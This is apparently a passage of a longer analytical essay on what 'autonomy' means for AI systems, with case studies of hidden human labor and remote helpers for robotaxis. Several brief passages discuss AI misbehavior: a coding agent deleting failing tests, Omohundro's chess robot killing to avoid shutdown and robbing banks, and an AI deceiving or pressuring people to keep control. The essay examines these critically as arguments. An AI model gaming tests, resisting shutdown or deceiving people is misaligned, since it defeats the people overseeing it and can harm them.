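A self-employed plumber is autonomous because she has no boss, even if customers choose most of her jobs. Ferreira (2026) defines AI autonomy somewhat similarly in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. He calls an agent autonomous if no principal, meaning the person or organization it acts for, retains authority over it. A principal gives an agent a mandate, an authorization that the principal can revoke. Ferreira calls an agent with a mandate "delegated", however little help it needs. A car that drives itself is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

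On this view, where an agent's goal came from doesn't affect whether the agent is autonomous. An agent can be autonomous even if someone else wrote its goal, if that person then gives up all say over how the agent pursues it. Ownership doesn't rule out autonomy either, since an owner may be able to shut an agent down without having any authority over what it does.

Ferreira's sense of autonomy therefore concerns an agent's standing more than its behavior. An employee who steals from the till is still an employee, and an agent that breaks its instructions is still delegated as long as its mandate remains in force. Ferreira would count its conduct as a violation, but the agent could do great damage against its principal's wishes without becoming autonomous in his sense.

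### Doing without human labor

Many labor critics assume another sense of autonomy, independence from human labor, without defining it. Kirk's view that AI only appears independent depends on this sense. The mildest version rules out only run-time dependence, so it is the same as operational autonomy. A stricter version also rules out upkeep dependence, and the strictest rules out training-time dependence as well.

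Nothing meets the strictest definition of autonomy. People build every machine, and every labor scholar was raised and taught by other people and eats food that others grow. A critic can accept this and say that nobody is autonomous. Pianca and Santucci see dependence more favorably and argue that real artificial autonomy, especially in social settings, can come about only through interdependence with people and other actors. But if everyone depends on others, dependence alone can't make an AI system less autonomous than an office worker. A critic who wants to show that it is less autonomous needs a narrower measure, such as how much help each needs to finish the same job.

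### Confusion and blindness

Disagreements over autonomy result partly from two mistakes that Johnson and Verdicchio describe, one of which they call "confusion about autonomy". AI researchers call a machine autonomous when it works out its course of action as it runs. The public associates the word with human freedom, so people picture a machine with free will and its own interests, and they fear that programming won't be enough to control it.

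The other mistake is "sociotechnical blindness", or overlooking the people an AI system needs in order to exist. They include the people who decide what research to fund, write the software, choose where to use it, and monitor and maintain it. Labor scholars would add annotators and moderators, whom Johnson and Verdicchio barely consider.

Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish a "computational artefact", which is the machine with its program, from an "AI system", which is the artefact together with the people and institutions that make it useful. A military drone may select a target by itself, but people decide when to launch it, and governments treat its strike as an act of war. People are always part of the AI system, but the artefact can still be autonomous in the engineers' sense, as in their example of the Roomba. Someone can therefore accept almost everything labor scholars say about hidden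 workers and still call the artefact autonomous.

They go too far, however, when they place the behavior of artefacts "in the control of the humans that design them". They argue that software and hardware limit what a machine can do. A Roomba can't fly, and a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users didn't also learn to use internet banking. But designers can limit a machine without controlling everything it does within those limits. OpenAI didn't intend GPT-4o to start flattering people, yet it did so while staying within the limits of a chatbot. The limits are also much wider for an agent that can write and run new programs than for a vacuum cleaner.

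### Two arguments that change meaning halfway

Both critics and enthusiasts can go wrong by letting "autonomous" change its meaning in the middle of an argument. A critic might argue as follows:

1. The coding agent needs human labor.
2. Anything that needs human labor is not autonomous.
3. Anything that is not autonomous does not act independently.
4. So the coding agent does not act independently.

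Premise 2 is true if "autonomous" means independent of all human labor, and premise 3 is plausible if it means working without human involvement. Neither meaning makes both premises acceptable, because an agent may have needed thousands of annotators in training but need no one while it runs. The critic can repair the argument by starting instead from the premise that the agent will fail at a particular task unless someone works while the agent does it. It follows that the agent doesn't do that task alone. But the critic needs evidence about that task, and the conclusion won't cover others.

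An enthusiast, or someone who is frightened of AI, might make the opposite mistake:

1. The coding agent runs unattended all night.
2. Anything that runs unattended is autonomous.
3. Anything autonomous has goals of its own.
4. So the coding agent has goals of its own.

Here premise 2 uses "autonomy" in the engineers' sense and premise 3 uses it in the philosophers' sense. The program that prints prime numbers also runs unattended, and it has no goals of its own. AI companies define agents more modestly than this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which language models keep "control over how they accomplish tasks". Both definitions describe agents carrying out tasks, without requiring that they choose them.

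"Goals of its own" is also ambiguous. It can mean goals that a system chose, which would be self-legislation, or goals that nobody meant it to have. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded in training whenever its program passes every test might sometimes delete the tests it fails. It might then come to aim at a clean test report instead of a working program. Nobody wanted the agent to have that goal, but the agent didn't choose it after reflection either. To find out whether it has such a goal, researchers would have to watch what it does when a clean report and a working program require different actions, since the length of time it runs would tell them little about its goals.

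### What losing control would take

Warnings that people could lose control of AI may seem to need self-legislation. Wheeler starts from the intuition that a machine poses the threat in question only once it is fully autonomous. That fits the scenario he has in mind, a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge from ours. Other scenarios need much less. In a 2016 chapter that Johnson and Verdicchio quote, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Steve Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot and a person who tries to unplug it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

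1. The robot's goal rewards chess and nothing else.
2. The robot takes whatever action best serves its goal.
3. If the person unplugs it, it will play no more chess.
4. The goal attaches no cost to murder.
5. The robot is able to kill the person.
6. So the robot kills the person to avoid being unplugged.

Omohundro writes that the robot "will become a killer out of the drive for self-protection". He also expects it to break into computers and rob banks to get money and computing power.

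The argument requires a badly designed goal, the ability to plan and act in the world, and enough operational autonomy that nobody has to approve each step. It doesn't require self-legislation, because no premise depends on the robot having chosen its goal. Premise 2 is even more plausible if the goal is fixed, since a robot that could revise its aims might lose interest in chess. The argument doesn't require the absence of a principal either, because the owner may have the right to unplug the robot but be unable to do so.

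Johnson and Verdicchio object to premise 5. They argue that a robot built to move chess pieces could kill only if someone had given it suitable sensors, a weapon or a strong arm, and software to control them, and they call any other view "nothing short of magic". This is a good objection in the case of the chess robot, but it is weaker for an agent that people deliberately equip with a web browser and the means to run its own code, because these tools have so many uses. Even with these tools, premise 5 would hold only if the agent were skilled enough to use them against people and people failed to stop it in time.

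A machine that relies on people for electricity and repairs can't keep running for long if they all refuse to help, though it could still do serious harm in an hour. To keep control for years, it would have to be largely self-sufficient or keep people working for it, perhaps by paying or deceiving them. Feng and colleagues raise the related worry that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

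Self-legislation would bring a different danger, because a machine that could revise its final goal might give up a good one. Dennis explains that *Fully Autonomous AI* challenges the assurance that people can rely on a machine if they define its final goal properly.

Wheeler also describes a risk from machines with only the milder kind of autonomy, which people create by handing over control of some task. Researchers altered pictures of cars in ways too small for a person to see, and a neural network that had previously recognized cars failed to recognize the altered ones. Wheeler worries that a weapon might classify things in equally strange ways when it has to tell combatants from civilians, and that it could kill the wrong people even without having any plan for its life.

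### Five systems compared

The table applies each sense of autonomy to five systems. A person remotely controls the humanoid robot's movements. The Go program learned by playing against itself and was rewarded for winning.

| System | Operational autonomy | Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Self-legislation | Free of any principal | Independence from human labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
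| Thermostat | High in one tiny task; disputed | Low | None | None | No; someone sets the temperature | Needs nobody while it runs, but people make and repair it |
| Teleoperated humanoid | Little or none; partly disputed | Low | None | None | No; people direct it | Needs an operator throughout |
| Driverless taxi | High; disputed if it asks for help | Low | Chooses maneuvers, not the destination | None | No | Needs cleaning, repair and sometimes remote help |
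| Self-play Go program | Full during a game | Low | Chooses moves, not the game | None | Disputed | Needs no human example games, but engineers build and run it |
| Coding agent | Depends on its settings | Low | Chooses methods, not the task | None; disputed at the edges | No; it works for a developer | Needs a lot in training; help during a task varies |

The thermostat is a borderline case because writers disagree about whether learning is necessary for autonomy. It responds to the temperature as it runs, without help, which roughly fits Johnson and Verdicchio's account. Pianca and Santucci would call it automatic rather than autonomous because it can't learn or adapt, and they say the same of a driverless subway. Ferreira thinks a thermostat is too simple to be an agent but counts its temperature setting as a minimal mandate.

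The humanoid's autonomy rating depends on which task we mean. If software keeps the robot balanced while an operator moves its arms to fold a shirt, the robot is autonomous at balancing but not at folding.

Wheeler says that a car which must get input from a human, on board or remote, before it categorizes or acts isn't autonomous "in any reasonable sense of the term". That is fair for a car that needs human input at every junction, but it seems too strict for one that needs it once in fifty trips, especially as Wheeler himself treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Such a car drives itself except when it needs help, so its degree of autonomy depends on how often that happens and what the remote person then does.

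Ferreira gives a self-play game agent as an example of an autonomous agent, but he also says that an owner who records an agent's goals and keeps the authority to override them is its principal. A company that enters its Go program in a tournament, and can withdraw it halfway through, looks a lot like a principal, so by his definition some self-play programs would be delegated. Self-legislation is easier to rule out. The program may find moves that no human player had thought of, but a programmer supplies the reward, as Pianca and Santucci note.

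The coding agent has no fixed level of operational autonomy because a developer can make it ask before every command or let it work overnight. It also sets smaller goals, such as writing a test before changing the code, but these serve the developer's goal, so they fall short of self-legislation. The distinction is less clear for some experimental robots that Pianca and Santucci describe. These robots find and set their own tasks, but they do so under a very general aim, such as to be curious, that their programmers chose.

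## When people do the work that a machine is said to do

A machine has no operational autonomy in a task that a hidden person does for it. Labor critics can therefore refute a claim of autonomy most directly by pointing to impersonation, the last of Tubaro and colleagues' three categories.

The classic case is the Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. It appeared to play strong games against human opponents, but a person hidden inside chose the moves. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* quotes an account that says a series of owners exhibited the machine for 84 years. Some people suspected a trick, but nobody proved it in public until an owner's son revealed the secret after a fire destroyed the machine in 1854.

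The Turk couldn't have played chess without its hidden player. Recent cases are rarely that simple, because people may do the whole task, check the machine's work, or label data for its next version, and news stories often confuse these roles.

### Robots on stage

Just Tech's essay on the robotics lab describes a conference speaker who asked his humanoid robot to "give me a hug". The robot embraced him, and the audience applauded. An operator just out of their sight was controlling the robot's every movement with a virtual-reality headset and a remote. The spoken request gave the false impression that the robot had understood him, though the essay doesn't quote him calling it autonomous.

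At a robot race in a hallway, four engineers accompanied one team's humanoid through an obstacle course. Two steered it by keyboard and remote, and two supported a frame that would hold the robot if it fell. People in the hallway could presumably see all four engineers, but the camera operator filmed only the robot.

In both cases, people did at least part of the task, which the essay reports from direct observation. The hug is a clear case of impersonation. The race is less clear, because the essay doesn't explain whether software worked out each step and kept the robot balanced. If it did, the robot was walking by itself while people chose its route. The support from the pair holding the frame counts as run-time help only if the robot would have fallen without it. The essay's conclusion that people did what the robots appeared to do fits the hug better than the race.

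### Nate

In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission also filed a civil case. The allegations below come from the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. As of early October 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a plea, trial or verdict, and the law presumes Saniger innocent.

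Nate's customers could find a pair of sneakers on a shop's website and tap once to buy them. The company said its AI would then choose the right size, enter the payment and delivery details and confirm the order. Saniger allegedly told investors that Nate could do this "without human intervention", apart from some unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million.

Prosecutors allege that Nate's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases by hand. Morris (2025), reporting on the charges for Fortune, says there were also workers in Romania. The Justice Department doesn't explain how investigators discovered the manual work, but Nate had an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and called the data a trade secret.

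If the allegations are true, the contractors did the task that Nate credited to its AI. The company had some AI, which Saniger had bought from another firm and hired data scientists to improve, but it never completed purchases consistently. In the fall of 2021, he allegedly told engineers to build bots for some of the orders, after assuring people that Nate didn't use "dumb bots". A purchase that a bot made without human help would count as operationally autonomous, even though investors had paid for something more sophisticated.

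### Just Walk Out

Customers in Amazon's Just Walk Out shops take what they want and leave without going through a checkout. Amazon says cameras, sensors and software work out what to charge them. The Information's *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled* reported that the team behind the system had trouble controlling costs and selling it to other big retailers.

Other outlets repeated the report's figures. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, over 1,000 remote employees labeled video for training and reviewed cases where the system failed. In mid-2022, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. According to press coverage collected in Ohio State University's *How does Just Walk Out know what I'm buying?*, most of these employees were in India, and when The Information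 first reported on them, Amazon confirmed that it used human moderators but wouldn't say how many.

The story changed as it spread in April 2024. *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* (Wooden, 2024) describes reports that the shops relied on 1,000 people in India watching security cameras. Amazon (2024) called such reports "erroneous" and said that its staff label shopping data to improve the software but don't watch live video to produce receipts. Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out* corrected another garbled version, in which Amazon was dropping the technology altogether.

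Amazon denies that workers watch shoppers live, but it does not dispute much of the original report. In a statement in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, the company acknowledges that staff may check "a small minority" of visits when the software isn't fully confident.

So the dispute is about how many sales were reviewed by people and what the reviews were used for. A small minority is hard to reconcile with 700 in 1,000, but the rate may have fallen after mid-2022, or most of the reviews may have produced training data without affecting anyone's bill. Labeling old footage would mean the system depended on people for training and upkeep, while checking a doubtful visit before charging the customer would mean it depended on them at run time for that visit.

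As with Julie Desk's emails, even if people reviewed every purchase before Amazon charged for it, that wouldn't show that the software was usually wrong. Amazon could largely settle how often the software was wrong by publishing how many receipts its reviewers corrected.

### Builder.ai

Journalists have twice accused the app-building company Builder.ai of faking its AI, with different evidence each time. In August 2019, when the company was still called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal examined its claim that AI largely automated the making of mobile apps. *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy*, by Newley and Parmy Olson, cited several current and former employees who said the company was exaggerating. According to an extract posted by Slashdot (2019), which also mentions internal documents, engineers in India and elsewhere did most of the work of assembling code.

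Engineer.ai replied that it had never claimed to automate all app development, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Should Engineer.Ai Be Blamed For Exaggerated Claims?*. The Next Web reported in *This startup's 'AI' to build your apps* (2019) that the company called its method "Human-assisted AI", a term that showed people were involved but not how much they did.

The second accusation came in 2025, when Builder.ai collapsed. The International Business Times story *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees* was one of many claiming that hundreds of engineers had pretended to be Natasha, the company's AI assistant. The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting.

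The Pragmatic Engineer, which had also repeated the story, retracted it after talking to former employees. They said that about 15 engineers had built a real code generator that used the GPT and Claude language models. It planned the code, wrote tests and submitted its work only if the tests passed. Separately, Builder.ai used 500 to 1,000 developers from outsourcing firms in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere to build apps for clients with its tools. The figure of 700 probably came from these developers. They did much of the work, but the company didn't hide them completely. In a 2021 pitch, Natasha promised that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's app.

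The correction relies heavily on unnamed engineers who feared that the story would hurt their careers, so they had a reason to defend the product. But their account is plausible, because by 2024 a language model could write code faster than people posing as one. Their account and the 2019 report could also both be right, since the 2019 report was about an earlier product.

Builder.ai's downfall had more to do with its accounts than with people posing as software. The company cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, according to the Financial Times. Crosby (2026) reported in *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* that Indian authorities filed a criminal complaint against the founder in April 2026 over money allegedly siphoned from an electronics manufacturer. The law firm Debevoise describes a similar mismatch in another case in *DOJ Signals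 AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026). US officials presented that case as AI-enabled fraud, but the charges concerned sham transactions and false disclosures about revenue and customers.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its accounts had discussed their own consciousness, announced the end of the human age and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, shared a post calling for private spaces where agents could talk without people watching. MIT Technology Review later found that a person posing as a bot had written the post, according to Business Today (2026).

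People could easily pose as bots on Moltbook. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that security researchers found an open database that let them read and change everything on the site. The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. These figures don't establish who wrote the posts, since one person can leave dozens of agents running.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people intervened. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, at least four hours apart, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would disrupt that pattern. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.1, while gaps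 of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours give about 1.4.

Li treated accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3% of accounts) and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), with the rest in between. None of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account.

These percentages are not very reliable. They leave out the 82% of accounts that had posted fewer than five times, and Li had no set of posts whose real authors were known. An agent that woke every four hours and had a 50% chance of posting each time would score about 0.7, so it would not be classified as autonomous even if no human intervened. The accounts that Li calls autonomous also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, though an agent on the standard schedule would wake at most six times, so some of them may have been simple scripts.

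Li's main check on the method was a shutdown after the security breach. When the site came back, people had to reconnect their agents. Li writes in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that scheduled agents resumed before their operators did. The shutdown can't confirm the method until someone resolves that contradiction.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as human control. *On Moltbook*, a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes MIT Technology Review as calling even the bots' own posts "more puppetry than autonomy". *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls the agents "not fully autonomous" because people write the files that set their personalities and topics. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) says most of them run by themselves on schedules, and people occasionally guide some of them.

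People who wrote posts under an agent's name were impersonating it. Someone who tells an agent to argue about consciousness sets its task, but the agent still writes the argument. Someone who only gives an agent a personality and leaves it running contributes even less to what it writes. "Puppetry" is a poor word for that last case because the agent keeps writing after the person leaves.

### From one fake to the next system

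Proof that people secretly did a machine's work shows only that a particular product didn't do a particular task by itself at a particular time. If the charges against Saniger hold up, Nate's software wasn't doing the shopping when he said it was, but that wouldn't show that no software could. The Turk needed a person inside it to play chess, but a chess program on a phone can now beat grandmasters without anyone choosing its moves.

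Nor does one company's fake tell us how another company's product works. An argument that it does might run as follows:

1. Some companies have secretly used people to do what they said AI was doing.
2. This company says that AI does its work.
3. So people are secretly doing this company's work.

Past scandals don't show that a given AI product is probably run by hidden workers unless we also know how common such fakes are among similar products. We can't learn that from a list of scandals. Journalists and prosecutors look for deception, so the list leaves out most honest products, and it also leaves out fakes that nobody has caught. The story that 700 engineers were posing as Builder.ai's AI shows the danger of judging a product this way, because it matched a familiar pattern and many outlets printed it without checking.

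Evidence about the system itself can sometimes rule out a hidden worker. If someone runs a downloaded language model on a laptop with the internet switched off, nobody elsewhere can be typing its answers.

Critics can accept all this and still reply that the repeated concealment matters. Just Tech's essay says that the pattern is "broader than any one company" and cites Gray and Suri's research. Companies can profit from hiding workers, and they control most of the records that would reveal the practice. On this view, a company that advertises autonomy should have to prove it, rather than leaving the public to prove that each new product is a fake.

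This is a good argument about who should provide the evidence. Nate's investors asked questions before investing, and prosecutors say that Saniger answered them falsely while keeping the automation rate secret. A company's word and a polished demonstration are therefore both weak evidence. Better evidence would be an independent count of how many tasks the system finishes without help from anyone, including contractors.

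A claim that a product is autonomous is unproven until someone checks it, but that doesn't make it false. Critics who say that people are secretly doing the work also need evidence about that product, such as pay records, internal logs or testimony from the workers.

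## Remote helpers for driverless cars

A driverless taxi's software can contact a person elsewhere when it can't reliably work out what to do. The companies that run these taxis admit to using these helpers, whereas the Turk's chess player was kept secret. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its helpers publicly in 2024. But neither Waymo nor its main US competitors will say how often their cars get help, which makes it hard to judge how much a car could do alone.

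Much of what the public knows comes from an investigation by Edward Markey, a US senator. On 3 February 2026, he sent seven companies questions about remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a vehicle that still does the driving. The companies disagree about what the job resembles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. In Waymo's letter, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents deal with a car only when it sends a request.

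### How a Waymo car gets help

McNamara describes a request roughly as follows:

1. The car's software finds a situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent whose training covers that type of request. Until then, no agent has been watching the car.
3. The software stays in charge of the car and keeps working on the problem. Most of the time, it finds an answer before the agent replies.
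4. If it doesn't, the agent answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds.
5. The software compares the suggestion with what the car's sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean.

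Agents can't steer, brake or accelerate, and Waymo doesn't rely on them to prevent collisions. The one partial exception is for a car stopped in a lane of a high-speed road, which a specially trained agent can move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it reaches the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo said nobody had done this outside training.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that month that the car "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task", the industry's term for steering, braking and reacting to traffic. Eschaton's *Word Games* (2026), a blog post that quotes him, replies that people "just frequently tell the cars where to go and what to do". The post has no evidence for "frequently", but it is right that advice can be part of driving. A remote agent who works out a path around a parked van has done some of the task, even if software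 turns the wheel.

### Advice and teleoperation

In teleoperation, a distant person directly controls the vehicle's movements, so latency, the delay as signals travel between car and person, matters much more. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 feet in 300 milliseconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 investigative report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay this long can make remote driving dangerous. An agent choosing a path for a stationary car can tolerate the delay more easily. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad.

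Tesla allows both advice and teleoperation. According to Tesla's letter, its staff can change a car's path, nudge it a short distance and, as a last resort, take direct control. They can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this is rare and lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The car has no operational autonomy while a person is driving it. Tesla doesn't disclose how many times staff take direct control.

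At May Mobility, agents can approve driving choices the car proposes that may fall outside its pre-approved behavior. Motional's agents can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area. As with Julie Desk's emails, requiring someone to approve a plan doesn't show that the plan would have failed without approval.

A June 2026 version of a California bill distinguished advice from control in a similar way. According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), a remote driver performs real-time braking, steering or acceleration, while a remote assistant gives advice when the vehicle "encounters a situation it cannot manage". That wording implies that the car needs the advice, whereas Waymo says some of its cars' requests are precautions.

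### The school bus in Austin

In Austin, Texas, a driverless car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

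Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It does, and it also suggests that this safeguard is weakest when a remote helper identifies something for the car. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting an identification, since it presumably sent the question because its software was unsure.

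Markey's office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated scene. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, while the Waymo agents who need only a local license work in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a picture delayed by a fraction of a second would probably have shown them too. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

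The incident is better evidence that agents influence the cars than that the cars need them. The car had stopped correctly by itself, and a person's mistake seems to have made it start driving again. Nobody knows what it would have done without an answer. But Waymo's software hadn't been reliable around school buses either. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already said a software issue contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on.

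Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to update the software. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened a query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query concerns whether the recall worked, as Chen explains in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Peña responded to earlier criticism by saying that Waymo cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and do better than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning.

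### How much attention 70 people can give

At the February hearing, Peña declined to say how many remote agents Waymo had, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. Later that month, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week, the fleet drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides.

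These figures limit how much help the cars could have received. A week has 604,800 seconds, so 70 agents working around the clock provide about 42.3 million seconds of attention:

- 42.3 million seconds ÷ 4 million miles = about 10.6 seconds per mile
- 42.3 million seconds ÷ 400,000 rides = about 106 seconds per ride

This assumes each agent helps one car at a time and never pauses. The real limit was somewhat lower, because the mileage and ride figures are minimums and some of the 70 agents deal with collisions, police and towing.

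If Waymo's count is right, 70 people could control at most one car in 43 at any moment. That would refute a popular online theory that people secretly drive the whole fleet. Futurism reasonably concludes that the ratio supports Waymo's claim that software controls the cars the vast majority of the time.

Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* calls the number of agents an important clue to how often the cars need help. But that number only sets an upper limit on how much help the cars get, because agents spend part of their shifts waiting. If, hypothetically, agents were busy a fifth of the time, the cars would get about 2 seconds of help per mile.

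The maximum attention that remote agents can give each ride has probably changed since February. Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Unless Waymo has added agents, that maximum is now lower.

In November 2023, the New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, said that its cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and that the cars resolved many requests before a person looked at them. Waymo's staffing doesn't show that its cars request help less often than Cruise's did. If they requested it as often, Waymo's 70 agents could still spend 26 to 53 seconds on each request, and Waymo says its exchanges typically last only seconds.

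### Asking for help and needing it

Even an accurate request rate wouldn't show how much the cars depend on help. A cautious car might send ten requests on one trip when it would have made the right choice each time without a reply. Another car might send only one request, at a flooded road, but be unable to continue until someone answers. If that answer takes 20 seconds of a half-hour trip, a person has helped for only about 1% of the time, even though the car couldn't have finished without that person.

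Whether a car depends on help also varies with whether its task is to avoid a crash or to finish the trip. If no remote agent responds, Aurora's trucks are supposed to do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose contact. When Motional's agents can't resolve a problem remotely, the car stays stopped and the company may send someone to it. In each case, the vehicle may have avoided a crash without help, but its passenger or cargo hasn't arrived. A company can therefore truthfully say that its cars are safe without remote agents, even if some trips need them.

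Stopping can also cause trouble for other people. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that during a San Francisco power failure in December 2025, Waymo cars froze and blocked other cars because the traffic lights were out. An average of 10.6 seconds per mile is little guide to a night like that, when many cars may need help at once. If 500 cars requested help at the same moment and 70 agents were working, 430 cars would have to wait.

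The need for remote help also changes as companies improve their software. According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but the total number of requests may not have fallen if other kinds have increased. Motional also turns paths that agents have reviewed into training data, so an agent who helps one car through a blocked street may reduce the need for help later.

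The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars encountering situations that they "have no script to handle" as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and counting. This resembles Gray and Suri's last mile, in which people handle what the software can't yet do. Progress in one city may therefore not show how much help the cars need in the next.

### Markey's reading and the companies'

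Markey's office argues that if agents frequently help the cars, then the cars rely heavily on people, which undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. Nobody outside the companies knows whether agents help frequently. Even if they do, that wouldn't quite show that the cars rely heavily on people, because agents can give help that the cars don't need.

The report's better argument is that a car that stops when it loses its connection, and waits for it to return, seems to need someone at the other end. That is a good reason to suspect that the car depends on remote helpers, but Motional says it stops its cars "out of an abundance of caution" and to keep track of its fleet. If so, the cars stop partly because of a company rule, and their stopping doesn't prove that they couldn't have continued.

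The companies, in turn, overstate the cars' autonomy. They emphasize that software always controls the vehicle, and Waymo calls its driving "fully autonomous". But a person can decide what a car does without touching its controls, as the agent in Michigan apparently did. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers had in the same areas, over 127 million miles. Agents presumably gave advice on some of those miles, so the figure reflects the cars and their helpers together and doesn't settle how autonomous the cars are.

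Waymo's reasons for withholding its request rate are hard to reconcile. The company wrote that the raw number "is not material to understanding the performance" of its software, but also that the data Markey requested would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. May Mobility objects that publishing the rate could mislead people because companies don't measure it in a standard way. Companies could address this by agreeing on a definition and, until then, publishing their own definitions alongside their rates.

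About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines, where outside vendors help supervise them. Whether they do ghost work, as Gray defines it, depends on what Waymo tells its customers. The company has published explanations of remote assistance, but a passenger who hears only "fully autonomous" could reasonably think no human helps the car.

### The missing data

Four measurements would do most to settle the dispute:

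| Measurement | What it would show | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | How often cars ask for help | No rates; Waymo says its own has fallen |
| Requests resolved before an agent answers | How many requests turned out to be unnecessary | Waymo says the "vast majority", without a figure |
| Outcomes when no help comes | How much safety and trip completion depend on help | Plans for pulling over or stopping, but no counts |
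| Advice rejected, and wrong advice followed | How well the software checks what agents tell it | A few examples of how rejection works, but no rates |

The most direct evidence of how much driverless cars depend on remote agents during a trip is what happens when no help comes. A company could replay real requests for help in a simulator, without the agents' answers, and count how many trips the software completes safely. It should report results separately for hard situations, such as blackouts and emergency scenes, because a high failure rate there could go unnoticed among thousands of easy miles.

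As of late November 2026, none of the seven companies appears to have published how often its cars request help, and new rules may not change that. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1246, which defines remote assistance and remote driving. It takes effect in July 2028. The summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) doesn't mention any duty to report how often cars request help.

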